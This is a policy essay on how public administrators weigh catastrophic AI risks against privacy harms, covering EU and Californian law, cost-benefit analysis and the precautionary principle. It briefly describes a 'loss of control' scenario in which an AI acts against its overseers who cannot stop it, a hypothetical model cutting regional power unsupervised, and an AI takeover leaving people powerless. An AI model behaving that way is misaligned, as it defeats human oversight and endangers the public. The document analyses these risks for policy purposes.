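# How governments should weigh catastrophic AI risks and privacy harms

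## The decision public administrators face

Governments have to deal with two kinds of harm from artificial intelligence at once. One is a possible disaster, such as an AI-assisted attack on a power grid or an engineered epidemic. AI has not yet caused anything of that size, and experts disagree about how likely it is to do so. The other kind is already happening. AI systems, and the large stores of personal data that feed them, expose people's records, help fraudsters and lead officials to wrong decisions about individuals. A ministry or city government has a fixed budget and few people who understand the technology, so working on one problem usually leaves less time for the other.

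### Three roles of a public body

What officials can do about either problem depends on their job. Some regulate the companies that develop AI. The European Commission, for example, has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, ask for access to a model to evaluate it, and require the provider to reduce a risk. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The Commission treats these powers as a fallback if technical talks with the companies fail.

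American states have gone less far. California's frontier AI law (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. Developers must also report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. New York and Illinois have since passed their own oversight laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California does not yet have a safety standard that a frontier model must meet before release, as Moses points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026). In September 2026, the governor ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on mandatory independent checks and kill switches.

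Public bodies also buy AI and run it on citizens' data, for example to sort benefit claims or select tax returns for audit. The officials responsible can do a good deal without any new law. Before a system goes live, they can carry out a privacy impact assessment, a documented review of how the system will affect people's personal information. They can withhold data the task does not need, write a right of inspection into the contract, and end the contract if the system performs badly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* recommends independent evaluation and clear accountability for high-stakes uses, along with a way to intervene when a system behaves unexpectedly. It adds that a human in the loop means little unless that person can exercise judgment.

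Emergency planners cannot stop a company from releasing a model, but they can prepare hospitals, utilities and police in case something goes wrong. Britain assesses natural disasters, pandemics, cyberattacks and infrastructure failures in a single national exercise, which local first responders use to prepare for the most damaging scenarios. Recchia and Belfield, two risk researchers at Cambridge, present it as an example to follow, along with Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures, whose staff work through possible futures without trying to predict which will happen. California combines emergency planning with regulation. Its emergency office, Cal OES, receives developers' incident reports, and the office's California Cybersecurity Integration Center also invites confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks that developers see in their internal use of frontier models.

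An administrator's role partly determines which risk to prioritise. Someone who buys software for a benefits office can prevent many privacy harms but hardly any catastrophes, while nearly the reverse is true of an emergency planner. Regulators feel the conflict most because they must handle both problems with too few staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a finding by the organisation Pour Demain that the Commission's AI Office will have too few people and too little money for its enforcement work. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

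The EU's timetable for regulating AI gives an idea of how such choices turn out. Its powers over frontier models took effect on time. But Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that lawmakers postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, which include software for screening job applicants and assessing benefit claims, until 2 December 2027. This does not necessarily mean that the EU ranks catastrophes first, because the same package of amendments banned AI systems that generate sexually explicit images of people without their consent. That ban took effect on 2 December 2026, a year before the postponed date for the high-risk rules.

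### What counts as a catastrophe

Catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills very many people or does comparable economic or social damage, but the threshold varies enormously between sources. In *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, a legal paper on how US agencies should evaluate such dangers, Phillips-Robins (2022) reserves the term for threats that could kill at least tens of millions of people. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about events that cause more than one million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or equally grave damage to things like democratic norms. California's legislators set a far lower threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than one billion dollars in property damage, in a single incident to which a frontier model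 materially contributed.

*Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, defines an event as catastrophic if it demands the highest level of response from the state and is at first unmanageable or mismanaged. It sets no minimum number of deaths. Existential risks are more severe because they would overwhelm every state and end in human extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation.

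Suppose a frontier model, acting without human supervision, cuts the power to a region for two weeks in winter, and the blackout kills 3,000 people and destroys property worth 20 billion dollars. The harm would far exceed California's legal threshold for a catastrophe, but it would fall below the expert survey's thresholds for deaths and monetary losses, and far below the legal paper's threshold. Two officials who agree about what AI is likely to do can therefore give very different odds of "an AI catastrophe" because they define the term differently.

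Four routes to catastrophe come up most often:

- **Cyberattack.** AI can find flaws in software and write the code to exploit them. Executives at leading AI companies expect a large event of this type, one that could cut off banking, the internet or even power and water, as Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports.
- **Biological weapons.** Models can supply expert-level laboratory instructions. Several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make such weapons, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*.
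- **Loss of control.** An AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it, and they cannot readily stop it. Bengio and colleagues judged, on evidence from before December 2025, that the systems of that time could not yet pose this danger but were improving in the relevant skills.
- **Concentration of power.** Whoever owns the most powerful systems gains wealth and influence that nobody else can check. This route may involve no single dramatic event, which makes it hard to fit into an emergency plan.

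### What counts as a privacy harm

Privacy harm is injury to people from collecting, exposing, inferring or misusing information about them, including wrong decisions based on it. For example, a benefits office might use software to match its claimants against other public records. If the software confuses a woman with a namesake who has a well-paid job, the office might stop her payments. It could take her two months to get them back, leaving her behind with the rent, without anyone outside her family hearing of it.

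Curi describes a recent mass case, a campaign against financial organisations in South Korea. A hacker in China, who seems to have worked alone, allegedly used tools built on Chinese AI models, including DeepSeek, to steal the data of tens of thousands of bank customers, and then asked Anthropic's Claude Code for help finding places to sell it. The two problems overlap here, since the theft was both a cyberattack and a privacy harm, and better-defended banks would have been safer from both.

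### Comparing a certain loss with an unlikely one

The usual way to compare a sure loss with a possible one is expected value: the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A ticket with a one-in-ten chance of paying 50 dollars has an expected value of 5 dollars (0.1 × 50, plus 0.9 × 0), even though no holder ever receives 5 dollars. The same arithmetic works for harms. Take a privacy failure that costs 50 million people 200 dollars each, and a catastrophe that would cost a trillion dollars and has a 1% chance of happening:

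| | Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy failure, certain | 50 million × $200 | $10 billion |
| Catastrophe, 1% chance | 0.01 × $1 trillion + 0.99 × $0 | $10 billion |

On expected value alone, an agency should pay the same to prevent either one. It might still have good reasons to treat them differently, though some of those reasons favor giving more weight to one and some favor the other.

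Catastrophic harm is harder to reverse than most privacy harm, which favours guarding against the catastrophe. A government could in principle compensate for privacy harms by sending everyone a cheque for 200 dollars, and carry on much as before. A trillion-dollar disaster would probably bring deaths and ruined institutions, which no later payment could put right. Some privacy harms are also irreversible, though, since nobody can recall a leaked medical file.

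Who bears the loss also matters. If the trillion fell on the same 50 million people, each would lose 20,000 dollars. Economists usually assume that a dollar matters more to people the fewer they have, so losing 20,000 dollars hurts more than a hundred times as much as losing 200. That is a reason to value the catastrophe at more than 10 billion dollars. But the average privacy loss can also mislead, because most of the 50 million may suffer little more than annoyance while a few thousand lose their savings or their jobs.

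However, an agency can check the privacy figure of 200 dollars against complaints, court awards and earlier breaches, while it has no comparable records for the 1% chance of catastrophe. If the true chance is one in a thousand, the expected loss drops to 1 billion dollars; if it is one in twenty, the loss rises to 50 billion. A budget officer will therefore find the privacy figure much easier to defend before a legislature.

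Some people think the risk of an AI catastrophe is not just hard to estimate but deeply uncertain, meaning that experts cannot give, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or even the list of outcomes. The economist John Maynard Keynes, whom Phillips-Robins quotes, wrote in 1937 that on such matters "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". His examples included the price of copper twenty years ahead and the prospect of a European war. If AI catastrophes are similar, the second row of the table cannot be given a number. Phillips-Robins rejects deep uncertainty as a guide to policy because officials who do nothing are also making a bet.

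The shape of the risk also matters. Human height follows a bell curve, with 95% of American men between 5 ft 3 and 6 ft 3 and nobody ever reaching 9 ft. Stock prices are more prone to extremes. Phillips-Robins notes that between 1871 and 2021 the S&P 500 index of American shares rose 50.3% in its best month and fell 26.4% in its worst. A bell curve with the same average and spread would predict extremes of only about 16% and −15%. A distribution like this, in which extreme outcomes are much more common than under a bell curve, has a fat tail. Pandemics, wars and earthquakes also have fat-tailed distributions.

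When losses are fat-tailed, a record without extreme losses is a poor guide to future costs. If 99 incidents cost $10 million each and the next costs $100 billion, the average cost per incident rises from $10 million to about $1 billion. An agency that set its budget by the first 99 would have underestimated that average by a factor of about a hundred.

### Is the probability low, and why do governments neglect it?

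The probability of an AI disaster is disputed, though officials tend to classify such disasters as "low-probability, high-impact" events. For each of many separate AI risks, most of the experts' answers in the 2026 survey imply more than a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe within five years. Forecasters who used a far higher death threshold gave far lower estimates. Many industry insiders told Curi that they expect a major event within six to twelve months, though an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company does not treat its own crisis scenarios as inevitable. A "major event" in that sense could also cause far fewer than a million deaths.

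The disagreement is partly about what AI is. The Federation of American Scientists distinguishes three groups: people who think AI is overhyped, people who think it is powerful but normal and will spread through institutions over decades, and people who expect systems more capable than humans. Each group interprets the same cyberattack differently. Officials cannot simply wait for the disagreement to end, because they face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, an ineffective rule may become entrenched, but if they wait for conclusive data, society may be exposed in the meantime.

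Governments tend to neglect rare dangers. Voters seldom reward a politician for spending money now to prevent something decades away, so each leader has a reason to leave it to the next. Protection against a pandemic or a runaway AI system is also a public good, which everyone benefits from whether or not they paid for it, so each country is tempted to let others bear the cost. People also tend to dismiss small probabilities and events they have never lived through. Recchia and Belfield say governments have not yet had the harsh experience that would teach them to prepare. In a 2022 survey of the field, Phillips-Robins found no public regulatory assessment that tried to put a value on preventing pandemics, bioterrorist attacks or hostile AI.

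Those explanations fit AI less well than they did. If the insiders are right about the next twelve months, the disaster would fall within a normal term of office. Lawmakers in Brussels and several American states have also already acted. The public-good problem remains, since a safer model in California protects people in Kenya who paid nothing for it. Privacy protection has a similar weakness, because a person who has lost 200 dollars rarely finds it worth hiring a lawyer.

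There are five competing views on what governments should do. Supporters of cost-benefit analysis would estimate the harm from catastrophes, however roughly, and weigh preventing them against other uses of the money. Those who favour precaution think that if the worst outcome is grave enough, governments should guard against it before anyone knows how likely it is. Others would look for measures that work acceptably in many different futures instead of arguing over forecasts. People who put innovation first see more danger in rules that hold back useful technology, and want regulators to step in mainly where there is evidence of real harm. The last group would begin with privacy violations and other harms people are suffering now, because the victims already exist and governments know a good deal about how to help them.

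## The case for cost-benefit analysis that counts catastrophes

In cost-benefit analysis, officials compare a policy's costs and benefits in money, weighting uncertain outcomes by their probability. American agencies already do this for rules on car brakes or air pollution. Their economists estimate how many lives a rule would save, convert them into dollars and compare the total with what the rule would cost. Supporters of the method want agencies to treat an engineered epidemic, or an AI system that its operators cannot stop, in the same way. They argue that leaving such disasters out of the calculation values them at zero, which is hardly more scientific than a rough guess.

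Most of the debate concerns the United States, where cost-benefit analysis has the longest official history. In 1981, President Reagan ordered agencies to regulate only where the benefits outweigh the costs. President Clinton kept the principle in Executive Order 12866 of 1993, which remains in effect (Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi 2026, *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*). The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a small White House office, reviews the agencies' analyses. Its parent body, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), publishes Circular A-4, the manual for writing them.

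### Putting a price on a small risk

The method starts from what people will pay for a little more safety. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to cut their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $11.8 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life. American agencies estimate it mainly from the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs, while European agencies tend to use surveys that ask people what they would pay.

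Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, give the official US figures for the value of a statistical life in 2021. The Department of Transportation used 11.8 million dollars, within a range of about 7 million to 16.5 million. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Department of Health and Human Services both used close to 12 million. A round figure of 13 million allows for some of the inflation since then.

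Suppose an AI-assisted attack would kill 10 million Americans and has a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening each year. On average, that is 1,000 deaths a year. A programme that cut the chance by a tenth would save 100 expected lives a year, worth 1.3 billion dollars. The government should be willing to spend up to that much on it.

Cost-benefit analysis does not favour catastrophes as such, and officials can use the same method to value privacy protections. If a privacy rule offered the same 1.3 billion dollars in benefits at a lower cost, an agency that could afford only one of the two rules should choose the privacy rule.

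Nobody knows whether the 1 in 10,000 figure is right. Break-even analysis partly avoids this problem by working backwards from the cost. Suppose the programme costs $500 million a year and the attack would do $130 trillion of harm (10 million deaths at $13 million each). The programme then pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of the attack by at least about 1 in 260,000 ($500 million divided by $130 trillion).

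Experts who disagree about the risk may still agree that the programme would reduce it enough to justify the cost. To break even, the programme has to remove about 0.4% of the risk if the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, and about 8% if it is 1 in 20,000. If the chance is below 1 in 260,000, even a programme that worked perfectly would cost more than it was worth, so break-even analysis narrows the disagreement about probability but doesn't settle it.

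Nobody has to pay the 130 trillion dollars, a figure that may look absurd because it is roughly four times what the American economy produces in a year. The programme costs each American about 1.47 dollars a year and, going by the official value of a life, people would pay about that much for so small a gain in safety.

### The interests of people alive now

Many of the people who worry most about extinction are longtermists, who care especially about humanity's distant future going well. They often argue that a catastrophe could prevent enormous numbers of people from ever living. Shulman and Thornley think that a democratic government cannot base its policy on that argument, because many voters reject it and because following it consistently would require extreme sacrifices from the living for tiny reductions in risk. A government might, for example, have to cut Social Security and medical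 care to pay for self-sufficient colonies deep underground.

Shulman and Thornley instead ask what Americans should pay for their own safety. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they take most of their probabilities from the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord's estimates for the next hundred years are a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% chance of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war. The AI figure combines a 50% chance that human-level AI arrives by 2120 with a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it does.

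| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a global catastrophe in 100 years | 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) | 17% |
| Chance in the next ten years | the same risk in every decade | 1.85% |
| American lives saved by cutting that chance by 0.1 percentage points | 0.055% × 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value at 7 million dollars a life | 181,500 × $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
| Value today, if the benefit comes after ten years | discounted at 7% a year | $646 billion |
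| Part that goes to Americans already alive | 80% of $646 billion | $517 billion |

The proposed package of measures would cost less than $400 billion over the decade, and it passes a cost-benefit test even if future generations count for nothing. Under the risk estimates used, an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in a global catastrophe within ten years, around ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

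Shulman and Thornley deliberately make several of their inputs cautious. They use the lowest official value of a life and a high discount rate, and they assume that the government pays the full cost at the start. With the Department of Transportation's main value of a life, a 3% discount rate and their best guess that the risk falls by 0.5 percentage points, the benefits come to about $8 trillion, over twenty times the cost.

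The weakest input is the 0.1-point cut. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. This is a judgment that no experiment supports. On the cautious figures, the package breaks even at about 0.06 points, so a modest error would reverse the result. The margin also depends on how they value lives. At $100,000 per year of healthy life, which is closer to the value health economists use, the benefit is $412 billion, barely more than the cost.

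AI is also a smaller part of the package than the title might suggest. The itemised costs come to about 320 billion dollars, of which AI safety research and governance take up to 10 billion. Nearly all the rest goes on defences against pandemics, such as vaccines, protective equipment and a network that would monitor wastewater for new pathogens. An official can therefore learn little from the total about whether the AI spending is worthwhile. Judged separately on the same cautious figures, 10 billion dollars for AI would need to lower the chance of a global catastrophe over the decade by only about 1 in 65,000 to be worthwhile.

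The evidence is strongest for the pandemic spending. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have struck about once a century. Reducing the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth up to $32 billion a year. Nobody can do the same calculation for AI, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate their frequency.

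Treating Ord's AI estimate as a chance of mass death is also a problem. He defines an existential catastrophe as one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, and an AI takeover could do that by leaving people alive but permanently powerless. If none of his 10% involved mass death, the ten-year risk in the table would drop from 1.85% to about 0.8%. Such a takeover would still be a disaster, but the value of a statistical life can't be used to price it.

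### Getting catastrophes into the analysis

Shulman and Thornley discuss how much governments should spend, while Phillips-Robins is more concerned with getting officials to do the analysis at all. He proposed that Circular A-4 include a passage on catastrophic and existential risks. Agencies would estimate a policy's costs and benefits as usual, even where the figures were very uncertain, and would also have to justify the policy in words. He prefers this to the precautionary principle, which he thinks officials cannot use to decide which precautions to take.

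The circular covers only formal rules, but governments do much of their work on catastrophes in other ways, such as setting conditions for funding research on dangerous pathogens and maintaining safety procedures for nuclear weapons. Phillips-Robins therefore drafted principles for all departments. Each department would keep a register of the catastrophic risks in its field and look for ways to reduce them, and none could ignore a risk just because its probability fell below an arbitrary cut-off.

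Since the principles would not be binding, Phillips-Robins also proposed an executive order requiring yearly plans. Each agency with a relevant risk would send expert estimates of its probability and size to OIRA, explain how uncertain those estimates were, and propose what the agency, the wider government or Congress should do. The Department of Energy, for example, might have to estimate the chance that an AI-assisted attack would black out several states, and name the equipment that would make a long blackout less likely. Phillips-Robins hopes that publishing the plans would bring pressure from Congress and the public.

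He also gives a reason to doubt that they would. The 1993 order already requires agencies to hold yearly planning meetings and submit their priorities to OIRA, but he says this has become a routine with little influence on what agencies do.

### The short life of the 2023 guidance

When Phillips-Robins made his proposals, agencies were still using the 2003 version of Circular A-4. They discounted future effects at 3% and 7% a year, focused on costs and benefits to people in the United States, and reported foreign effects separately. When they could not quantify something important, OMB recommended break-even analysis as one of several aids. The legal scholar Daniel Farber, in Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022), called this guidance on unquantified effects "vague" and doubted that it had been up to date even in 2003.

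The Biden administration published a draft revision in April 2023. In a footnote, OMB encouraged analysts to consider whether a rule involving a catastrophic risk might impose costs on future generations. Winter, Van Ardsale and Frazier (2023), in *LawAI's thoughts on proposed updates to U.S. federal benefit-cost analysis*, welcomed the footnote but also asked OMB to set a minimum period that every analysis must cover and to make clear that a catastrophe counts as an important effect even when it is very unlikely. OMB did address the time period in general terms, explaining in its *Preamble* (2023) to the draft that if a rule's largest effects come more than 30 years from now, an analysis that omits them is insufficient.

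The final version of November 2023 also changed some of the arithmetic in favour of preventing disasters. Febrizio, Hay and Xie (2025) note in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* that OMB dropped the default assumption that society is neutral about risk. Analysts could then treat a gamble with a terrible possible outcome as worse than its average outcome. OMB also abandoned the 7% discount rate. The new default was 2%, falling gradually to 1.1% for effects in the 2160s, according to the National Law Review. A billion dollars of harm avoided fifty years from now is worth about $34 million today at 7%, but about $370 million at 2%.

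Winter and colleagues would have lowered the discount rate to zero for irreversible harms. Economists discount a future benefit partly because someone could invest the money in the meantime and have more later, which nobody can do with an extinct species. Winter and colleagues also praise Britain, where the Treasury includes the chance of a devastating catastrophe in its discount rate. This seems an odd model, because including that chance raises the rate, so benefits to later generations count for less. The Treasury is allowing for the possibility that disaster will wipe out a policy's benefits, which is different from counting the value of preventing the disaster.

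The new guidance began to apply to proposed rules in March 2024, and the Trump administration rescinded it in early 2025. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, dates the decision to January, while Febrizio and colleagues date it to February. The 2003 version has applied since.

Counting only American deaths can reverse the conclusion when a disaster is global. If the deaths from the attack that kills 10 million people were spread evenly across the world, about 4% of the victims, or 400,000 people, would be American. If the analysis counted only them, the programme worth 1.3 billion dollars a year would be worth about 52 million. To justify a cost of 500 million dollars, it would have to remove 96% of the risk.

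Newer policies have also weakened the cost-benefit test itself. The test formally applies to more agencies, since under the White House's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) independent regulators have obligations under the 1993 order too. But Fraas and colleagues describe a January 2025 order that requires agencies to repeal ten rules for each new one, and to save more from those repeals than the new rule costs. If an AI safety rule cost companies $500 million a year, the agency would have to find repeals that saved more than that, however many lives the rule was likely to save.

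In January 2026 the EPA declined to put a money value on the health benefits of a rule on gas turbine emissions because it considered the estimates too uncertain, although it had been making such estimates for about 30 years. If health benefits like these are too uncertain to count, an agency will struggle to count the benefits of preventing an AI catastrophe.

### When the expected loss has no limit

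Some doubts about the method would remain under any president. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that the usual calculation breaks down if catastrophic losses have a fat enough tail. His example, as Phillips-Robins retells it, was climate change. The UN's climate panel estimates a 90% chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the planet by between two and five degrees, which implies about a 5% chance of more than five degrees. Nobody knows whether the right distribution is a bell curve or a fat-tailed one. Under a bell curve, most of that 5% lies just above five degrees, and there is little chance of exceeding six. Under a fat-tailed distribution, there is more than a 1% chance of exceeding ten.

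Weitzman combined this with the standard assumption that a dollar matters more to people the less they have. In one common formula, welfare equals minus one divided by consumption. If consumption today is 1, welfare is −1. If a disaster cuts consumption to a tenth, welfare falls to −10, a loss of 9. If it cuts consumption to a hundredth, the loss is 99. As consumption approaches zero, the loss grows without limit.

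The expected loss then depends on whether the probabilities shrink faster than the losses grow. The invented probabilities in the table below fall by a factor of a hundred with each step down the thin tail, but only by a factor of ten with each step down the fat tail.

| Consumption left | Loss of welfare | Chance, thin tail | Expected loss, thin tail | Chance, fat tail | Expected loss, fat tail |
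|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.009 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.009 |
| 1% | 99 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.010 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 1 in 10 million | 0.0001 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.010 |

With the thin tail, the rows soon become negligible and the total settles at about 0.01, but with the fat tail every row adds another 0.01, so the total grows without limit. This is Weitzman's "dismal theorem", in which the expected loss is infinite and it seems that society should give up nearly everything it produces to make such outcomes a little less likely.

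Phillips-Robins replies that the loss must have an upper limit, which is human extinction. People do not treat even their own deaths as infinitely bad, since they accept some risk of dying in return for other things. A limit makes the total finite, but the answer then depends on where the analyst sets the limit. In the fat-tailed example, stopping after three rows gives an expected loss of about 0.03, and stopping after six gives about 0.06. Phillips-Robins concludes that officials should use the result to judge which direction policy should take, and not take the exact amount too literally. Shulman and Thornley avoid this difficulty by multiplying a fixed number of deaths by a fixed price.

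### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

Even a finite loss can outweigh every other consideration if it is large enough. The American judge Richard Posner put the cost of human extinction at 600 trillion dollars or more, and applied that figure to particle accelerators. Some scientists had suggested a tiny chance that an accelerator would create a "strangelet", a form of matter that could collapse the Earth into an extremely dense ball. At Posner's figure, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction has an expected cost of 600 million dollars. If an analyst instead values each of the world's 8.2 billion people at 13 million dollars, even a one-in-a-billion chance has an expected cost of more than 100 million dollars. Anyone who could describe a way for a project to end the world might then be able to stop it, a problem philosophers call Pascal's Mugging.

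Phillips-Robins shows why ignoring all very small probabilities is awkward. Nearly everyone would choose a policy with a 99.999% chance of saving a million lives over one that will certainly save one life. A policy with a slightly smaller chance of saving vastly more lives seems better still. After enough of these changes, the chance of saving anybody is close to zero, yet each change seemed an improvement. An official who rejects the last policy has to explain which change was not an improvement.

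His own solution is to trust an estimate less when it is both extraordinary and uncertain. For example, suppose that an agency's past programmes returned an average of 2 dollars in benefits for every dollar spent, with a standard deviation of 1. A new programme has an estimated return of 6 dollars, with a standard error of 1. If returns follow a bell curve, the agency should give its past experience and the new estimate equal weight and expect a return of 4 dollars. Another programme has an estimated return of 100 dollars, with a standard error of 50. The usual formula gives that estimate only 1/2,500 as much weight as past experience, so the agency should expect a return of about 2.04 dollars, which makes this programme a worse choice than the first.

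This works well against strangelets, but the result depends heavily on assuming a bell curve, which makes a hugely successful programme almost impossible. If a few past programmes had returned hundreds of dollars for each dollar spent, the promised return of 100 dollars would be more credible.

Phillips-Robins would also require a plausible case in words whenever an analysis relies on a small chance of an enormous loss. An agency that wanted to stop AI models from helping people make biological weapons could point to past laboratory leaks and to the Aum Shinrikyo cult, which tried to cause mass casualties with biological agents. It could then explain at which stage a safeguard would stop an attacker. Nobody could have made a comparable case about strangelets, which have never been observed.

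The problem arises only if the probabilities are tiny. Ord's estimate of 10% over a century is not tiny, and Shulman and Thornley's conclusion would hold even if the figure for AI were considerably lower. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, objects instead on grounds of deep uncertainty, because the likelihood of unprecedented events such as runaway AI is often difficult or impossible to quantify.

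### Agencies rarely have to justify doing nothing

A better formula may not help much if agencies don't have to use it. Livermore (2022) argues in *Catastrophic Risk Review* that the main barrier is institutional. Agencies choose what to work on for legal and political reasons, and OIRA checks the costs and benefits only after they have proposed something. An agency that proposes a safety rule must collect data, answer public comments, satisfy the White House and perhaps defend the rule in court. If it proposes nothing, it usually has to do none of this. Courts can in theory order an agency to act when it has delayed unreasonably, but Livermore calls that power "nearly a dead letter".

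Livermore is unconvinced by some economists' view that agencies are naturally overactive. If they were, they would propose every rule they could think of, and cost-benefit analysis would only have to weed out the bad ones. But senior officials do not earn more when their agency grows, and they may well prefer to avoid the controversy that comes with new rules. A court may also strike down a rule after years of work. AI regulation faced a further obstacle when he wrote, because no agency had taken the lead on AI as the EPA had on greenhouse gases.

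Livermore proposes that OIRA lead a regular, government-wide review of catastrophic risks. Officials would look for measures whose benefits exceed their costs, invite public comments, and recommend new rules, research funding or legislation. There are precedents for giving OIRA a more active role. Under George W. Bush, it sent agencies a dozen public "prompt letters" asking them to act, including one that urged the Food and Drug Administration to move ahead with labels for trans fats. Under Barack Obama, agencies reviewed their existing rules and identified several hundred changes expected to save billions of dollars.

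Congress has taken a small step in the same direction. Winter and colleagues point out that the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to submit a detailed assessment of catastrophic and existential risks. But an assessment does not make an agency weigh the consequences of its own failure to act.

Any of these reforms would need skilled people. *Guidance Is Not Enough* highlights a warning in both versions of Circular A-4 that "you cannot conduct a good regulatory analysis according to a formula." Analysts also need judgment, data and time. OIRA was already short of staff when Livermore made his proposal, and he wanted Congress to pay for the extra work. He concedes that the earlier campaigns may have diverted agencies from projects that would have done more good. A catastrophe review could likewise divert effort from privacy if the few officials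 who understand AI had to write risk plans instead of checking the systems their own agencies use.

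## The case for precaution

Cost-benefit analysis needs a probability, even a rough one. People who favour precaution doubt that anyone has a usable probability for the worst things AI might do, and they think governments should act without one. Their approach is called the precautionary principle. In its weak form, governments should not ignore a danger just because it is uncertain. In its strong form, they must take serious measures to prevent any serious harm they cannot rule out.

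The weak form of the precautionary principle requires little, but officials have sometimes failed to meet it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, refused to discuss terrorist attacks on nuclear facilities in its environmental impact statements because it could not quantify the risk (Farber 2012, *Uncertainty*). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, one motive for the principle is that decision-makers have often disregarded early warnings of damage they could have prevented.

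The strong form is more controversial. A ministry can rarely rule out serious harm from a new technology, so if it took the rule literally, it would have to restrict nearly every new technology. Supporters have therefore tried to define when the rule should apply and how much precaution it should require.

### Versions for catastrophes

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is a leading critic of the precautionary principle, but he makes an exception for catastrophes. Farber describes several versions that Sunstein has proposed, from mildest to strictest. Suppose an electricity company wants to let an AI system control its network. Under the mildest version, the regulator would have to consider a nationwide blackout even if it thought one was highly unlikely. Under the next, it would also require a margin of safety, much as a family insures its house although it expects to pay more in premiums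 than it will get back. It might make the company keep enough trained staff to run the network by hand, unless that cost too much. Under the strictest version, the regulator would identify the worst case and try to eliminate it, probably by barring the AI system from controlling the network.

The strictest version of precaution leads to maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) illustrates the rule with an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone following maximin picks B. If people knew the chance of the bullet was one in ten million, many would take A, so the case for B depends on not knowing the odds.

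Sunstein (2020) argues in *Maximin* that maximin is generally "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" because it is likely to make people worse off, but he sees four situations in which it is attractive. In two of them, the worst case is either fairly likely or so bad that even a small chance of it means a large expected loss, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis may lead to the same choice. In the third, the losses have a fat tail. In the fourth, a kind of deep uncertainty, officials can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them.

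Four years later, Sunstein was more specific about that last situation. He wrote that maximin makes most sense when the worst case under one option is much worse than under the other, neither option offers hugely greater gains, and following the rule does not itself cause very large losses. He gave the example of a technology that might bring 2 billion dollars a year in net benefits or might lose 10 million. Under maximin, the government would ban it, since a ban loses nothing. Most people would think that foolish, even without knowing any probabilities.

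### Does AI meet Gardiner's conditions?

Gardiner defends a version of the precautionary principle that applies only when nobody has reliable probabilities, when the people choosing care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and when the other options have outcomes they could hardly accept. He takes these conditions from the philosopher John Rawls and adds that the unacceptable outcomes must be realistic.

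AI meets the first condition at least in part. Sunstein asks whether the chance of horrific harm from AI in the next 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that anyone has a basis for answering. But he also thinks total ignorance is rare. Officials may be able to say that a risk lies between 1% and 5%, and that range may be enough for a break-even analysis of a cheap safeguard. Ignorance matters more for an expensive measure such as a ban, which might be wise if the risk is 10% but wasteful if it is 0.01%.

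The second condition is the hardest for AI to meet. Sunstein expects that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Gardiner thought climate policy met this condition because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. Sunstein disagrees, because higher energy prices would push some people into poverty. Individual uses of AI may meet the condition more easily. If letting a system switch off power lines without approval saves an operator only a few minutes a week, the company gives up little by keeping the operator involved.

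People could hardly accept human extinction, so the third condition depends on whether extinction is a realistic outcome. Hopster, a philosopher, notes that writers on precaution commonly demand a minimum of plausibility. Henry Shue calls this the "anti-paranoia requirement". Farber's draft guidance for American agencies, published by Legal Planet, gives officials a firmer test. They would have to analyse a catastrophe even if they considered it unlikely, provided that credible scientific evidence supported the analysis and it did not rest on pure conjecture.

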